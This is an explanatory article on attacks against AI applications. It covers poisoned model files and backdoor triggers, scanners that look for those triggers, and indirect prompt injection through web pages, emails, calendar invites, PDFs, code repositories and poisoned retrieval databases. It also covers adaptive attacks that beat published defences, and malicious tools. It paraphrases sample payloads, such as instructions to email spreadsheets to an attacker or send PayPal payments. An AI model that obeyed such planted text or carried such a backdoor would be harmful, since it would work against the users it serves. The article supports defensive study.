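
Fogel and colleagues tested the attack on eighteen models from seven families. With the trigger present, accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15% on average, and in another test the models included the attacker's web addresses in over 80% of replies. Without the trigger, performance did not measurably change. The attack also took control of agents' tool use in two standard benchmarks, bypassing every injection defence the benchmarks offer. The tampered files passed all of Hugging Face's automated scans.

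This was a demonstration, partly by a security company, and had no real victims. But many people could be exposed to such an attack. In April 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 1.8 million GGUF files. Model suppliers often publish only full-size weights, and volunteers produce the compressed versions that most people can run.

Templates are much easier to check than weights because they are readable text. Fogel and colleagues counted only 3,130 distinct templates among those 1.8 million files. A hosting site could compare each one with the original supplier's version and flag differences for review. A company can do the same for the few models it uses.

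### What a hash or signature proves

An attacker can sometimes replace a model by taking over the account name it was published under. Applications often download a model using its publisher's account name and the model's name. If the publisher deletes the account and the site lets someone else register the old name, an attacker can register it and upload a different model at the same address. Any application that still uses the address will download the attacker's files. Similarly, a dataset can collect an attacker's page if the attacker registers an expired domain that the dataset still links to.

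Checking a model file's cryptographic hash prevents this substitution. The hash is a short value computed from the file's contents, and in practice any change to the file produces a different value. A developer who has reviewed a model can record its hash and refuse to load any file that doesn't match. But the check only detects changes made after the hash was recorded, so a model that was already malicious will pass.

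A publisher can also show a model's origin with a digital signature. The publisher signs the hash with a private key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check that the holder of the private key approved those exact files. An attacker who takes over an abandoned name could not produce the old owner's signature. Signing would also reveal a changed template or added code, if the signature covers every file and not just the weights. Fogel and colleagues note that ordinary software has established standards for tracing a program from source to release, while open-weight models have nothing equivalent for templates.

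Signing is less useful for compressed models. Compression changes the weights, so the original supplier's signature no longer matches. Users then have to rely on the signature of whoever compressed the model, who may be a volunteer with no reputation to lose.

A valid signature shows who signed a model, but it doesn't show that the model behaves safely. If a supplier unknowingly trains on 250 poisoned documents, it will sign the backdoored model, and the signature will be valid. An attacker can also sign a model under their own name. Signatures and hashes are still worth using because they take little effort and reliably detect tampering after release. To find problems introduced before release, someone has to examine the model.

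### Scanning weights for backdoors

Trying every possible phrase to find an unknown trigger would take far too long. Models memorise some of their training data, and backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft use this to narrow the search.

Their scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and lets it continue in 510 different ways. Many of the outputs repeat parts of the poisoned examples. The scanner collects strings that recur in these outputs, splits them into candidate triggers and gives each candidate x a score:

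L(x) = average over test prompts of [γ·L_attn + δ·L_ent + ζ·L_div].

The first term measures the attention from the rest of the prompt to the candidate. The second measures how unpredictable the model's output is, and the third measures how probable its normal answer remains when the candidate is present. The Greek letters are the weights of the terms. A real trigger tends to make all three terms low, because the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt and then switches to the attacker's response. The scanner then tests whether any of the ten lowest-scoring candidates sharply changes the model's behaviour.

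The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed sentence, and 5 of 6 with one that made the model write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. This is a good result for a method that needs no knowledge of the trigger, but the researchers had made 45 of the 47 backdoored models themselves by fine-tuning, and poison from pretraining may not leak in the same way. Thirteen clean models are also too few to show that the scanner would work across a large public site, since a scanner with a 20% false-alarm rate would still have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none of them.

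The scanner also benefits from imprecise backdoors. Part of a trigger is often enough to activate one, so the scanner can succeed without finding the whole phrase. In the smallest model, just one of the trigger's five tokens activated the backdoor about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a backdoor to respond only to the exact trigger. This looks feasible, because the backdoored models that Souly and colleagues fine-tuned mostly ignored similar-looking triggers.

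Other backdoors may leak very little. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter. Only one of 512 short outputs sampled from it was related to the backdoor. The test used plain sampling without the rest of Microsoft's method, and the trigger was a writing style rather than a fixed phrase. Microsoft designed its scanner mainly for fixed phrases, so an attacker has a good reason to use other triggers.

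Hughes and colleagues tested a wider range of backdoors, using about 800 models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Three methods that optimise a prompt to produce the bad behaviour found general-purpose jailbreaks but never the planted trigger. A simpler method, which ranks a list of candidate triggers by how often they work, found the trigger wherever the backdoor was effective, but the researchers had put the trigger on the list. A defender could come close to this for a one-word trigger by trying the model's whole vocabulary, but there are far too many combinations to try for a phrase of several words.

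Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for traces of the trigger in the weights without running the model. The method identified one of the trigger's tokens in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models. When Khilar trained backdoors to evade it, traces of the trigger remained in the weights, but the method no longer ranked them first.

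## Planting text where an application will read it

An attacker without access to a model's training data or files can still write text that the finished application will read. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) gave the first full account of this attack, called indirect prompt injection. In one demonstration, a GPT-4 search application built for the test read a Wikipedia article with an instruction planted in the middle. The instruction made the model search for a meaningless string of characters, and that search retrieved a second prompt. An attacker who can make only a small edit to a page can therefore use that edit to make the application fetch more text from elsewhere.

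### Routes into another person's context window

Attackers can put text on their own web pages, or in a comment or job advert on someone else's, where an AI application will read it if it visits the page. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, a July 2026 report on criminal forums, describes plans to hide prompts in advertisements, which would load into pages the attacker doesn't control.

An attacker who plants text in an email can choose the victim and needs only their address. Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* describes an August 2026 laboratory test by the security company Forcepoint, in which hidden text took over an email summariser. The summariser had no defences, so the result is a worst case.

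A calendar invitation can be even less conspicuous. Proofpoint shows one that appeared in the victim's calendar before the victim accepted it, with a malicious prompt written as the meeting's agenda. An assistant that summarises the day's meetings would read the prompt even if the victim never opened the invitation.

Shared documents can carry instructions past a virus scanner. Proofpoint found a PDF of an ordinary-looking non-disclosure agreement that also contained an instruction to email all the spreadsheets to the attacker. The scanning service VirusTotal did not flag the file because it contained no malicious code. Proofpoint doubts that an agent would always read the part of the file containing the instruction.

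A company can't easily close its support form to strangers, because the form is meant for them. If an assistant reads the tickets and can also look up customer records, anyone who fills in the form can put text in the assistant's context alongside those records.

Code repositories expose programmers in a similar way, because a coding agent reads the files of whatever project it is working on. The Hacker News' *Amazon Kiro Prompt Injection Can Exfiltrate Sensitive Data Through Kiro Powers* (2026) reports a flaw in Amazon's coding tool that let attackers steal data through crafted files in a project. The victim only had to open the project and send the agent a message.

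On most of these routes, the model can read text that the user can't see. The user sees the rendered page or email, while the application may pass the model the source or all the text extracted from it. That can include text in the background colour, text one pixel high, comments in the source and descriptions attached to images.

### How a planted document gets retrieved

Like the forum post in NVIDIA's example, text planted in a document database does nothing until a search returns it. The search component, or retriever, turns the user's question into an embedding, a list of numbers like the one the database already keeps for each passage. It then scores how similar the question is to each passage, often by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings:

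S(Q, T) = (q · t) / (|q| |t|)

Here q and t are the embeddings of the question Q and the passage T, and a score of 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction. The application puts only the k highest-scoring passages into the context window, which is called top-k selection.

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) derives two conditions that a planted text must meet. The retrieval condition is that the text ranks among the top k passages for the attacker's chosen question. The generation condition is that the model gives the attacker's answer after reading the text. These conditions can conflict, because a text that just repeats the question would score very well on similarity but give the model no answer to repeat. Zou and colleagues therefore write each text in two parts, one to raise the similarity score and the other to support the false answer.

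Suppose k is 3 and an employee asks when the printing contract renews. The contract renews in March, but an attacker has planted passages that give the date as September. The scores below are invented.

| Passage | Score | Before the attack | One planted passage (A) | Three planted passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted passage A | 0.93 | – | retrieved | retrieved |
| Planted passage B | 0.91 | – | – | retrieved |
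| Planted passage C | 0.90 | – | – | retrieved |
| Renewal clause in the contract | 0.86 | retrieved | retrieved | left out |
| Email from the printing firm | 0.79 | retrieved | retrieved | left out |
| Staff guide to ordering leaflets | 0.71 | retrieved | left out | left out |

With one planted passage, the model receives both dates and might give either, but three planted passages would keep the contract out of its input. A single planted passage only has to score above 0.71 to replace the staff guide. Raising k would let more genuine text back in, but it would also lower the score a planted passage has to beat.

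Zou and colleagues tested the attack on Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, with a database of 2,681,468 genuine texts. They planted five texts for each target question, and the application gave the attacker's answer to 97% of those questions. Five earlier methods all scored below 70%. The test was black-box, meaning the attacker could not read the database or query the retriever or the model. More generally, they claim a 90% success rate for databases of millions of texts.

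Five texts are about 0.0002% of that database. The attacker's share of the data also mattered little in Souly's poisoning experiments, but the reason here is simpler. A planted text competes only with passages about the same subject, and there may be very few of those. But the attacker has to guess what people will ask and needs new texts for each question.

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) later reduced the number of planted texts to one per question. It reports that its attack, CorruptRAG, outperforms existing ones. Neither paper shows how well these attacks work on the retrieval systems companies run in 2026. Zou and colleagues used models such as GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, which are now several generations old, so their 97% is better evidence that the method works than of how large the risk is today.

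Poisoned retrieval can succeed even when the planted text contains no instructions. If an attacker plants the false statement "The contract renews in September", the model uses it just as it would use a true one. Training a model to ignore commands in retrieved documents wouldn't prevent this.

### What people have found on the open web

Three studies published in April 2026 looked for planted instructions on public websites. The most detailed is *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026). It searched about half of an October 2025 snapshot from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, and checked the matches. It confirmed injections on 9,676 pages among 1.2 billion addresses, about one in 124,000, and these pages were on only 285 hosts. Adding results from two other search services brought the total to 15,387 injections,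 about 87% of them invisible to a human visitor.

Most of these injections had aims other than theft. The largest group, 8,469 injections, was meant to make a model produce useless output, such as random numbers. Thousands of others were instructions to AI companies not to reuse a site's content or attempts to expose bots. About 1,500 promoted a product, a source or a person, including 48 for job candidates. Only 13 were attempts to extract confidential information, and nine of those targeted only the system prompt.

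Khodayari and colleagues then gave 100 of the injections to 13 models that had been asked to summarise the pages. The models followed the injections in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was 8% for small open models reading plain text and 0.6% for closed-source models. In six cases a model identified the injection and followed it anyway. The test didn't cover agents that can act on what they read, and crude injections copied from the web are weak evidence of what a skilled attacker could do.

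Google searched the same archive, using an AI classifier and human reviewers to sort the matches. It found mostly pranks, promotion, notes meant to improve AI summaries and attempts to keep AI agents away. One site tried to lure agents to a page that never finishes loading. The few attempts at data theft were unsophisticated, and Google thought the commands to delete a user's files were unlikely to work. Malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google published no counts, so it's hard to tell how many more there were.

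The third study, Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, makes the threat look more serious. Sewani works for Forcepoint, which sells protection against these attacks. One of his ten payloads contains step-by-step directions for an agent to send $5,000 through PayPal, and another directs payments to a donation link. Others contain instructions to delete files, provide an API key (a password that one program uses to access another) or open a site's administration page. The rest are meant to make assistants refuse to answer, send visitors to a site, advertise its author or produce unwanted text.

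Some of these look less like crime than Sewani suggests. The payload that requests an API key also tells the model not to reveal "the flag", which is what players look for in hacking contests, so the page may be part of a game. Another is labelled "AI funnies", which Sewani interprets as a disguise, but someone may just have found it funny. He also thinks similar wording on different sites points to organised tools. Khodayari and colleagues found even more repetition, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of the injections they found, but people copying a well-known joke would produce the same pattern. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) notes that neither Google nor Forcepoint found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

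Other cases show clearer signs of criminal intent. According to Proofpoint, the security research team Unit 42 found a scam page with hidden prompts meant to make an AI reviewer approve the page's advertising. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found sites with hidden text designed to make agents send cryptocurrency.

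A payload on a page harms someone only if an application reads the page, the model obeys, and the application is able to carry out the instruction. Sewani writes that in every case "a real-world action executes", but he names no agent that obeyed and no victim. The other two studies don't identify a victim either. Their searches would have missed many attacks, however, because they didn't cover private email or company documents, and because a site can hide an injection from visitors it doesn't recognise as AI agents.

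Criminals are also selling tools for these attacks. Proofpoint found advertisements for programs that generate malicious emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. The findings drew wide press coverage in August 2026, but Proofpoint calls the techniques experimental and suggests that criminals have little reason to switch to them while deceiving people still works so well. Interest does seem to be growing. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026) reports that mentions of AI agents, indirect prompt injection and MCP on 16 criminal forums rose by 67% between February and August, according to the security company Bitsight. That figure counts discussion, not attacks, and some of the discussion was probably about using agents as hacking tools.

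### Filtering what the application reads

Developers can restrict an application to text from approved sources. This works well for a database of company policies that only a few employees can edit, but an email assistant would have to ignore customers and suppliers. On the web, a list of approved sites leaves out useful small ones and still admits whatever strangers write on the large ones. In the Common Crawl data, about 19% of the injections were in material written by someone other than the site's operator, such as job adverts and comments.

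A less drastic option would be to limit how many of the top k passages can come from one author. In the printing example, a limit of one would keep the contract in the context window unless the attacker had several accounts. But it would also exclude useful passages whenever one employee had written most of what the company knows about a subject. And it wouldn't stop an attack like CorruptRAG, which needs only one text.

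Sanitising removes suspicious parts of a document and keeps the rest. Since most injections on the web are invisible, deleting everything a human reader couldn't see should remove most of them. But many applications strip a page's formatting code and keep all the text, and Khodayari and colleagues found that this raised the rate at which models obeyed injections from 1.1% to 3.9%. Stripping the code turns a hidden instruction into what looks like an ordinary sentence. An application should therefore work out what is visible before it discards the formatting.

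Even then, sanitising would remove some legitimate content. Websites use invisible text to describe images to blind visitors and to give search engines structured facts about a page. Comments in source code explain how a program works, so a coding agent would do worse without them. Sanitising also misses malicious text that is visible, including Sewani's file-deletion command and the false statements used in poisoned retrieval.

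Filters that look for known injection phrases also match articles about prompt injection, so deleting every match would remove articles that security teams read. Google found that most of its initial matches were harmless, and 57% of Khodayari's matches in Common Crawl were not injections.

Ingestion monitoring checks documents as they enter a database and records who added them. It could hold back several new documents that closely resemble one another, or one that suddenly becomes the top result for a common question. Filtering by perplexity, which measures how natural the text looks, is less useful, and Zou and colleagues found it insufficient against their attack. Resemblance to a likely question isn't proof of an attack, since an honest FAQ page also repeats a question and then answers it. A reviewer would have to check whether the answer is true, and new documents would be unavailable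 during the review. An application that searches the live web has no time for this review, because it reads each page moments after finding it.

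## Why models obey text they were only meant to read

Any filter will miss some planted text. The model then has to use that text as information without obeying it. Models often fail at this because of the form in which they receive text.

The system prompt, the user's request and any retrieved text all reach the model in one sequence of tokens, with no separate input for instructions. The chat template marks the role of each part, but the markers are also tokens in that sequence, and nothing checks a token's role before it influences the output. If the model obeys the user and ignores a command in a web page, it does so because training made that response more likely.

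The application adds the real role markers, so outsiders normally can't insert them, but they can choose the style of their text. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether the marker or the style affects the model more. They wrapped the same passages of web text in five different role markers and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify each passage's marker from the model's internal activity. Because the text didn't vary between markers, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers.

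The researchers then relabelled the users' messages in 200 real conversations as tool output. In the four models they tested, the probes still rated this text as 76% to 88% likely to be the user's and at most 20% likely to be tool output, because the style of the messages had more effect than their label.

This confusion also predicted which attacks would work. The researchers had an agent summarise web pages containing a hidden command to send out a private file, and they varied the text around the command in 212 ways. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent obeyed 2% of the commands that the probe rated least like user text and 70% of those it rated most like user text. Every version in the top 5% presented the command as the user's, sometimes just by saying so.

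The same probes suggest why long system prompts are less effective. The further a token is from the start of the sequence, the less the model represents it as part of the system prompt. Inserting more system markers did not change this.

Ye and colleagues conclude that models resist injections mainly by memorizing what past attacks looked like, and that they can't reliably identify where text came from. The probe results fit this explanation but don't prove it, since changing the wording could affect obedience in other ways. The four models tested had 20 billion to 120 billion parameters, and larger ones may represent roles better.

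### The comparison with SQL injection

An older attack, SQL injection, exploits a similar problem. Many websites keep their data in databases that take commands in a language called SQL. A carelessly written shop site might build a command by pasting a customer's search words between two quotation marks. If the customer types a quotation mark, the database can treat it as the end of the search words and run whatever follows as part of the command. Attackers have used this to copy or change entire databases.

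Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The developer gives the database a command with an empty slot and supplies the user's input separately. The database fixes the structure of the command before it processes the input, so nothing in the input can become a command.

David C warns that the comparison with SQL injection misleads developers who know how that problem was fixed, because they may expect an equally complete fix for prompt injection. A database processes commands and values differently, so a parameterised query can stop a value from being run as a command. In a language model, he writes, "there is only ever 'next token'". Delimiters and training can make a model more likely to treat a passage as data, but the model has no equivalent of a query parameter that would force it to.

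David C prefers to see the model as a confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate authority on their behalf when they lack that authority themselves. An assistant that can send an employee's messages becomes a confused deputy when it follows instructions in a stranger's email. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls models "inherently confusable". He therefore advises developers to limit what a confused model can do, and not to use one where the remaining risk is unacceptable. SQL injection became rare only after about a decade of breaches pushed developers towards safer defaults, and he fears that AI applications will go through a similar period of breaches.

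His argument is a good reason not to expect a guarantee from the model, but a developer can't use it to estimate how often a well-trained model will fail. A model that obeyed one injection in a million would be safe enough for many uses, even though it would still have no enforced boundary.

### Why refusing is not enough

A model can defeat a jailbreak by refusing, because the user is the attacker and the request is harmful. In an indirect injection, the user's request is legitimate. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the agent must then ignore the attacker's instruction and still use the text around it. If someone adds an instruction to the printing contract, the assistant should disregard it and find the renewal date. Stopping work whenever a document looks suspicious would prevent the theft, but anyone able to plant text could then disable the assistant.

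A test of a defence against injection therefore needs three figures: the attack success rate, the share of users' tasks the agent completes under attack, and the share it completes without one. A defence that made the agent refuse every request would reduce the attack success rate to zero, but the agent would complete none of the users' tasks.

### What model-level defences change and what they cost

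Instruction-hierarchy training teaches a model to follow the suppliers' order of precedence, in which retrieved text has no authority. It changes the model's weights but not the application. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B has had this training, but five prewritten attacks still succeeded against it 47% of the time on average in He and colleagues' tests. The tests used AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office, messaging, travel and banking tasks. The researchers had no version of the model without the training for comparison, so the result doesn't show how much the training helped or how it affected task completion.

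Structured separation is meant to make the boundary between instructions and data clearer. Spotlighting puts delimiters around retrieved text, and sandwiching repeats the user's request after it, both without changing the model. StruQ also marks the boundary, but it trains the model on examples with injected instructions so that it learns to respond as it would have without them. SecAlign instead uses pairs of responses to train the model to prefer the one that serves the user over the one that serves the attacker.

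In adversarial training, developers first run an automated attacker against the model and keep the injections that work. They can then train the model to copy the actions it took on the clean version of each task, which is supervised training. Alternatively, they can let it act and reward the result, which is reinforcement learning. He and colleagues' basic reward was

r = U × (1 − A),

where U is 1 if the agent completes the user's task and A is 1 if it carries out the attacker's. The agent scores 1 only when it does the first without the second.

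This training can make models worse at tasks that contain no attack. The researchers used it on two small models, with attacks collected by two published tools. Llama-3.1-8B completed 39 of 97 clean tasks before training, 15 or 16 after supervised training, and 25 or 29 after reinforcement learning. Qwen3-4B declined less, from 60 tasks to between 48 and 59. One likely reason is that an agent gets zero reward whether it abandons a task or obeys the attacker, so the reward doesn't distinguish between the two mistakes.

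Detectors inspect what goes into the model without changing the model itself. PromptGuard and PIGuard are classifiers that flag suspicious text, and in these tests the application discarded the whole flagged document. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent makes the same tool call again, the retrieved text probably caused it. The second run takes time, and MELON can block legitimate calls that depend on what a document contains.

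He and colleagues compared several of these defences on Qwen3-4B, averaging over five prewritten attacks:

| Defence | Attack success rate | User tasks completed under attack | User tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 44.5% | 61.9% |
| Spotlighting | 29.1% | 43.3% | 57.7% |
| Sandwiching | 17.1% | 49.1% | 60.8% |
| PromptGuard | 10.3% | 25.5% | 63.9% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% | 63.9% |
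| MELON | 3.9% | 37.7% | 54.6% |

Sandwiching roughly halved the number of successful attacks with almost no loss in task completion, since a two-point difference in the last column is only two tasks. The classifiers stopped more attacks, and they reduced task completion only when an attack was under way. Against one attack that imitates chat markers, PromptGuard let through 0.24% of attempts, but the agent completed only 16% of the users' tasks. With Llama-3.1-8B, however, PromptGuard also reduced the share of clean tasks completed from 40% to 32%, so a detector that doesn't affect clean tasks on one model may do so on another.

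### Attackers who adapt to the defence

All the attacks in that table were written in advance. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and injections with adaptive attacks, which use the result of each attempt to choose the next. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

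Every kind of defence did poorly against the adaptive search. Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and sandwiching, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. The success rate against Meta-SecAlign, a later version of SecAlign, rose from 2% to 96%, and StruQ failed in every case tested. The search evaded PromptGuard and two other detectors more than 90% of the time, and PIGuard, the best of the detectors, 71% of the time. It beat MELON 76% of the time without knowing how MELON worked, and 95% of the time with that knowledge.

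The researchers also held a contest with more than 500 human attackers. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human attackers collectively succeeded in all of them. Finding no vulnerability with an automated test is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

These figures show that someone who tries hard enough can break the defences, but they don't measure what a typical criminal would achieve, because Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers large computing budgets. The search against the detectors also had access to their confidence scores, which a real attacker may not have. The researchers still think detectors are worth using against unsophisticated attacks, although those they tested flagged more harmless text than other defences did.

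Even an adaptive test can miss a weakness if every attempt uses the same few techniques. *AutoPI* (2026) argues that robustness depends on the worst case, so leaving out one technique can make a model look safer than it is, even if the test tries the others many times. The same problem affects adversarial training, because a model can only learn from the attacks its developers collect.

### More training attacks and a weaker defence

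He and colleagues tested whether an attack tool that finds more injections also provides better training data. They ran two tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282. They then trained one copy of the model on each set by reinforcement learning and tested both copies with three unfamiliar attacks on 40 other tasks. In the worst case, the copy trained on PISmith's set obeyed the attacker in 19 tasks, compared with 11 for the copy trained on RL-Hammer's.

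They repeated the comparison with supervised training and with Llama-3.1-8B, and added a third set from their own tool, PIPETTE-Red. The table gives each trained model's worst result, as the number of tasks hijacked out of 40.

| Model and training | RL-Hammer set | PISmith set | PIPETTE-Red set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 6 | 5 | 1 |
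| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's set gave the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons with RL-Hammer's, but only the first difference is large. The others are one or two tasks and could easily be due to chance. PISmith's set for Llama was also barely larger than RL-Hammer's, at 1,783 injections against 1,671, so the two Llama rows give little evidence about the effect of set size.

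PIPETTE-Red's set of attacks was the largest for both models and gave the strongest defence every time, so having more attacks is not harmful in itself. The researchers think variety matters more. An attack tool earns its reward whenever an injection works, so once it finds a successful trick, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, it can reuse that trick on every task. PISmith and RL-Hammer both have features meant to encourage variety, but these respond to wording. The RL-Hammer paper had already reported that the tool could satisfy these features by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

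PIPETTE-Red uses a language model to describe how each successful injection redirects the agent, and keeps a collection of the methods found so far. A successful injection earns an extra reward if the collection doesn't already explain it. To compare the variety of each tool's attacks, the researchers measured how well its collection explained an unfamiliar family of injections, on a scale from 0 to 1. For Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer levelled off at about 0.20 and PIPETTE-Red reached about 0.60. Another language model assigned these scores, and nobody has checked them against human judgement. He et al. accept that narrow coverage may not be the only cause of the weaker defence.

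They also changed how the agent trains. Before each action, it checks whether the latest retrieved text tries to redirect it, and whether every planned tool call serves the user's request. To correct individual mistakes, the training scores each token y in the agent's output:

r(y) = log [p(y | told to ignore the injection) / p(y | told to obey it)].

The model itself produces both probabilities, from the same context but with a different hint each time. A positive score means the token is more typical of an agent ignoring the injection, so the training reinforces it. The developers can supply these hints because they planted the injection, but the agent doesn't receive them once it is in use.

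With the full method, Qwen3-4B completed 63 of the 97 clean tasks, three more than before training, and the five prewritten attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time. When attackers were allowed about 250 attempts per task, they hijacked between zero and four of the 40 test tasks, depending on the model and the attack. However, under one of these attacks, the largest model tested, with 27 billion parameters, completed 87.5% of users' tasks with the defence, compared with 97.5% without it.

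Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* notes that the researchers chose those 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B, so the rates describe known weak spots. However, the attackers were fairly weak. They used a 4-billion-parameter model to write their injections, and the same search hijacked Meta-SecAlign in only 5 of 40 tasks. Nasr and colleagues had reached a 96% success rate against Meta-SecAlign in a different test, so a stronger attacker would probably get past PIPETTE more often too.

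### What hundreds of human attackers found

In a public contest, people bring their own attack ideas, so the results don't depend on one attack program. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Leading AI companies and the UK's AI Security Institute sponsored it. Each attacker controlled one piece of outside content, such as an email or a code file. To win, they usually had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and give the user a final reply that did not reveal it.

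The attackers succeeded 8,648 times. Their success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents that called ordinary tools were the most vulnerable, at 4.8%, followed by agents operating a computer screen at 3.1% and coding agents at 2.5%. More capable models were not reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a hard science test, but attackers succeeded against Gemini almost twice as often.

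Although few attempts succeeded, attackers broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, after about 12,000 attempts. They could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, which made the contest easier than most real attacks. However, each attack had to succeed within a single agent turn.

An attacker can develop an injection against one product and use it on others. One template, which presented the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel, succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models with only small changes. The 44 selected attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 also worked on every other model, between 44% and 81% of the time.

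### How success grows with repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and no attempt affects another. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is

P(k) = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% over ten attempts and 63% over 100. An attacker who can keep sending emails to an assistant may therefore succeed even with an injection that fails on nearly every attempt.

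Developers have begun to publish results for several attempts in their system cards, the reports that accompany new models, so readers can compare the formula with measurements. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives that model's results on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, reproduces later figures for several models. VentureBeat reports figures for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface.

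| Model | Success in one attempt | Attempts allowed | Formula's prediction | Reported success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% |

The formula overestimates success in every row, and by more when the attacker has many attempts against the same model. The main reason is probably that some scenarios are harder than others. If half the scenarios were impossible to break and each attempt on the rest had a 2% chance of success, the average success rate per attempt would still be 1%, but after 100 attempts the attacker would have broken only about 43% of the scenarios. Attempts can also resemble one another, so if a model has learned to ignore a trick, a hundred rewordings of it may all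 fail.

Other kinds of dependence between attempts help the attacker. People learn from failures, copy methods that work and carry them from one model to the next. In Dziemian and colleagues' contest, successes rose roughly in line with attempts, but for some models they rose faster once someone found a reusable template. Participants also differed in skill, and a few produced a large share of the successes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier contest in which just over 62,000 of about 1.8 million attempts succeeded, or 3.4%. When the organisers later ran attacks from that contest against the models, ten attempts were enough to elicit nearly every target behaviour from most of them.

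A real attacker may get less feedback than these contestants. Someone who plants text in an email often can't see how the assistant responded, and repeated failures can alert the defender. David C recommends logging failed tool calls because an attacker will usually need to refine an injection before it works.

Recent models resist these attacks much better. In Gray Swan's general test, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8. Schneier lists Meta's Muse Spark as the best model from another company, at 16.5%. With a single attempt, attackers succeeded 3.1% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, a higher rate than against Opus 5 with 15 attempts.

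The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Anthropic's browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. That is a strong result, but 129 scenarios can't establish that the success rate is zero. If attacks succeeded in 2.3% of similar scenarios, a test of this size would still record no successful attacks about 5% of the time.

Figures from different system cards are also hard to compare. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 in a coding environment failed. For the later Opus 4.8, also in a coding environment, it reports that single attempts by an adaptive attacker succeeded 7.03% of the time, or 2.09% with safeguards. The difference probably comes from a harder test, since a newer model is unlikely to be so much worse.

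Simon Willison, who named prompt injection, agrees that training has made these attacks much harder. In June 2026, he discussed a case in which 6,000 attempts had failed, but still advised against deploying a system where an injection could cause irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed (Willison, 2026).

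## Compromised tools, connectors and skills

An attacker who supplies one of the assistant's tools can add text to the model's context in every session and can often run code as well, whereas one who emails a prompt injection has to wait for the assistant to read the message.

### Code, descriptions and results

A tool supplies an application with code to run, a description for the model to read, and results. When an application connects to an MCP server, it requests a list of the server's tools. Each entry has a name, a plain-language description and a schema for the tool's parameters. The application normally copies all of this into the model's context window, where the tool's results also go. The code may run on the user's machine or on the publisher's server.

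Any of these parts can be malicious even when the others are not. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Component Manipulation to System Compromise* that studies that classify malicious servers by their visible effects miss how attacks work across components.

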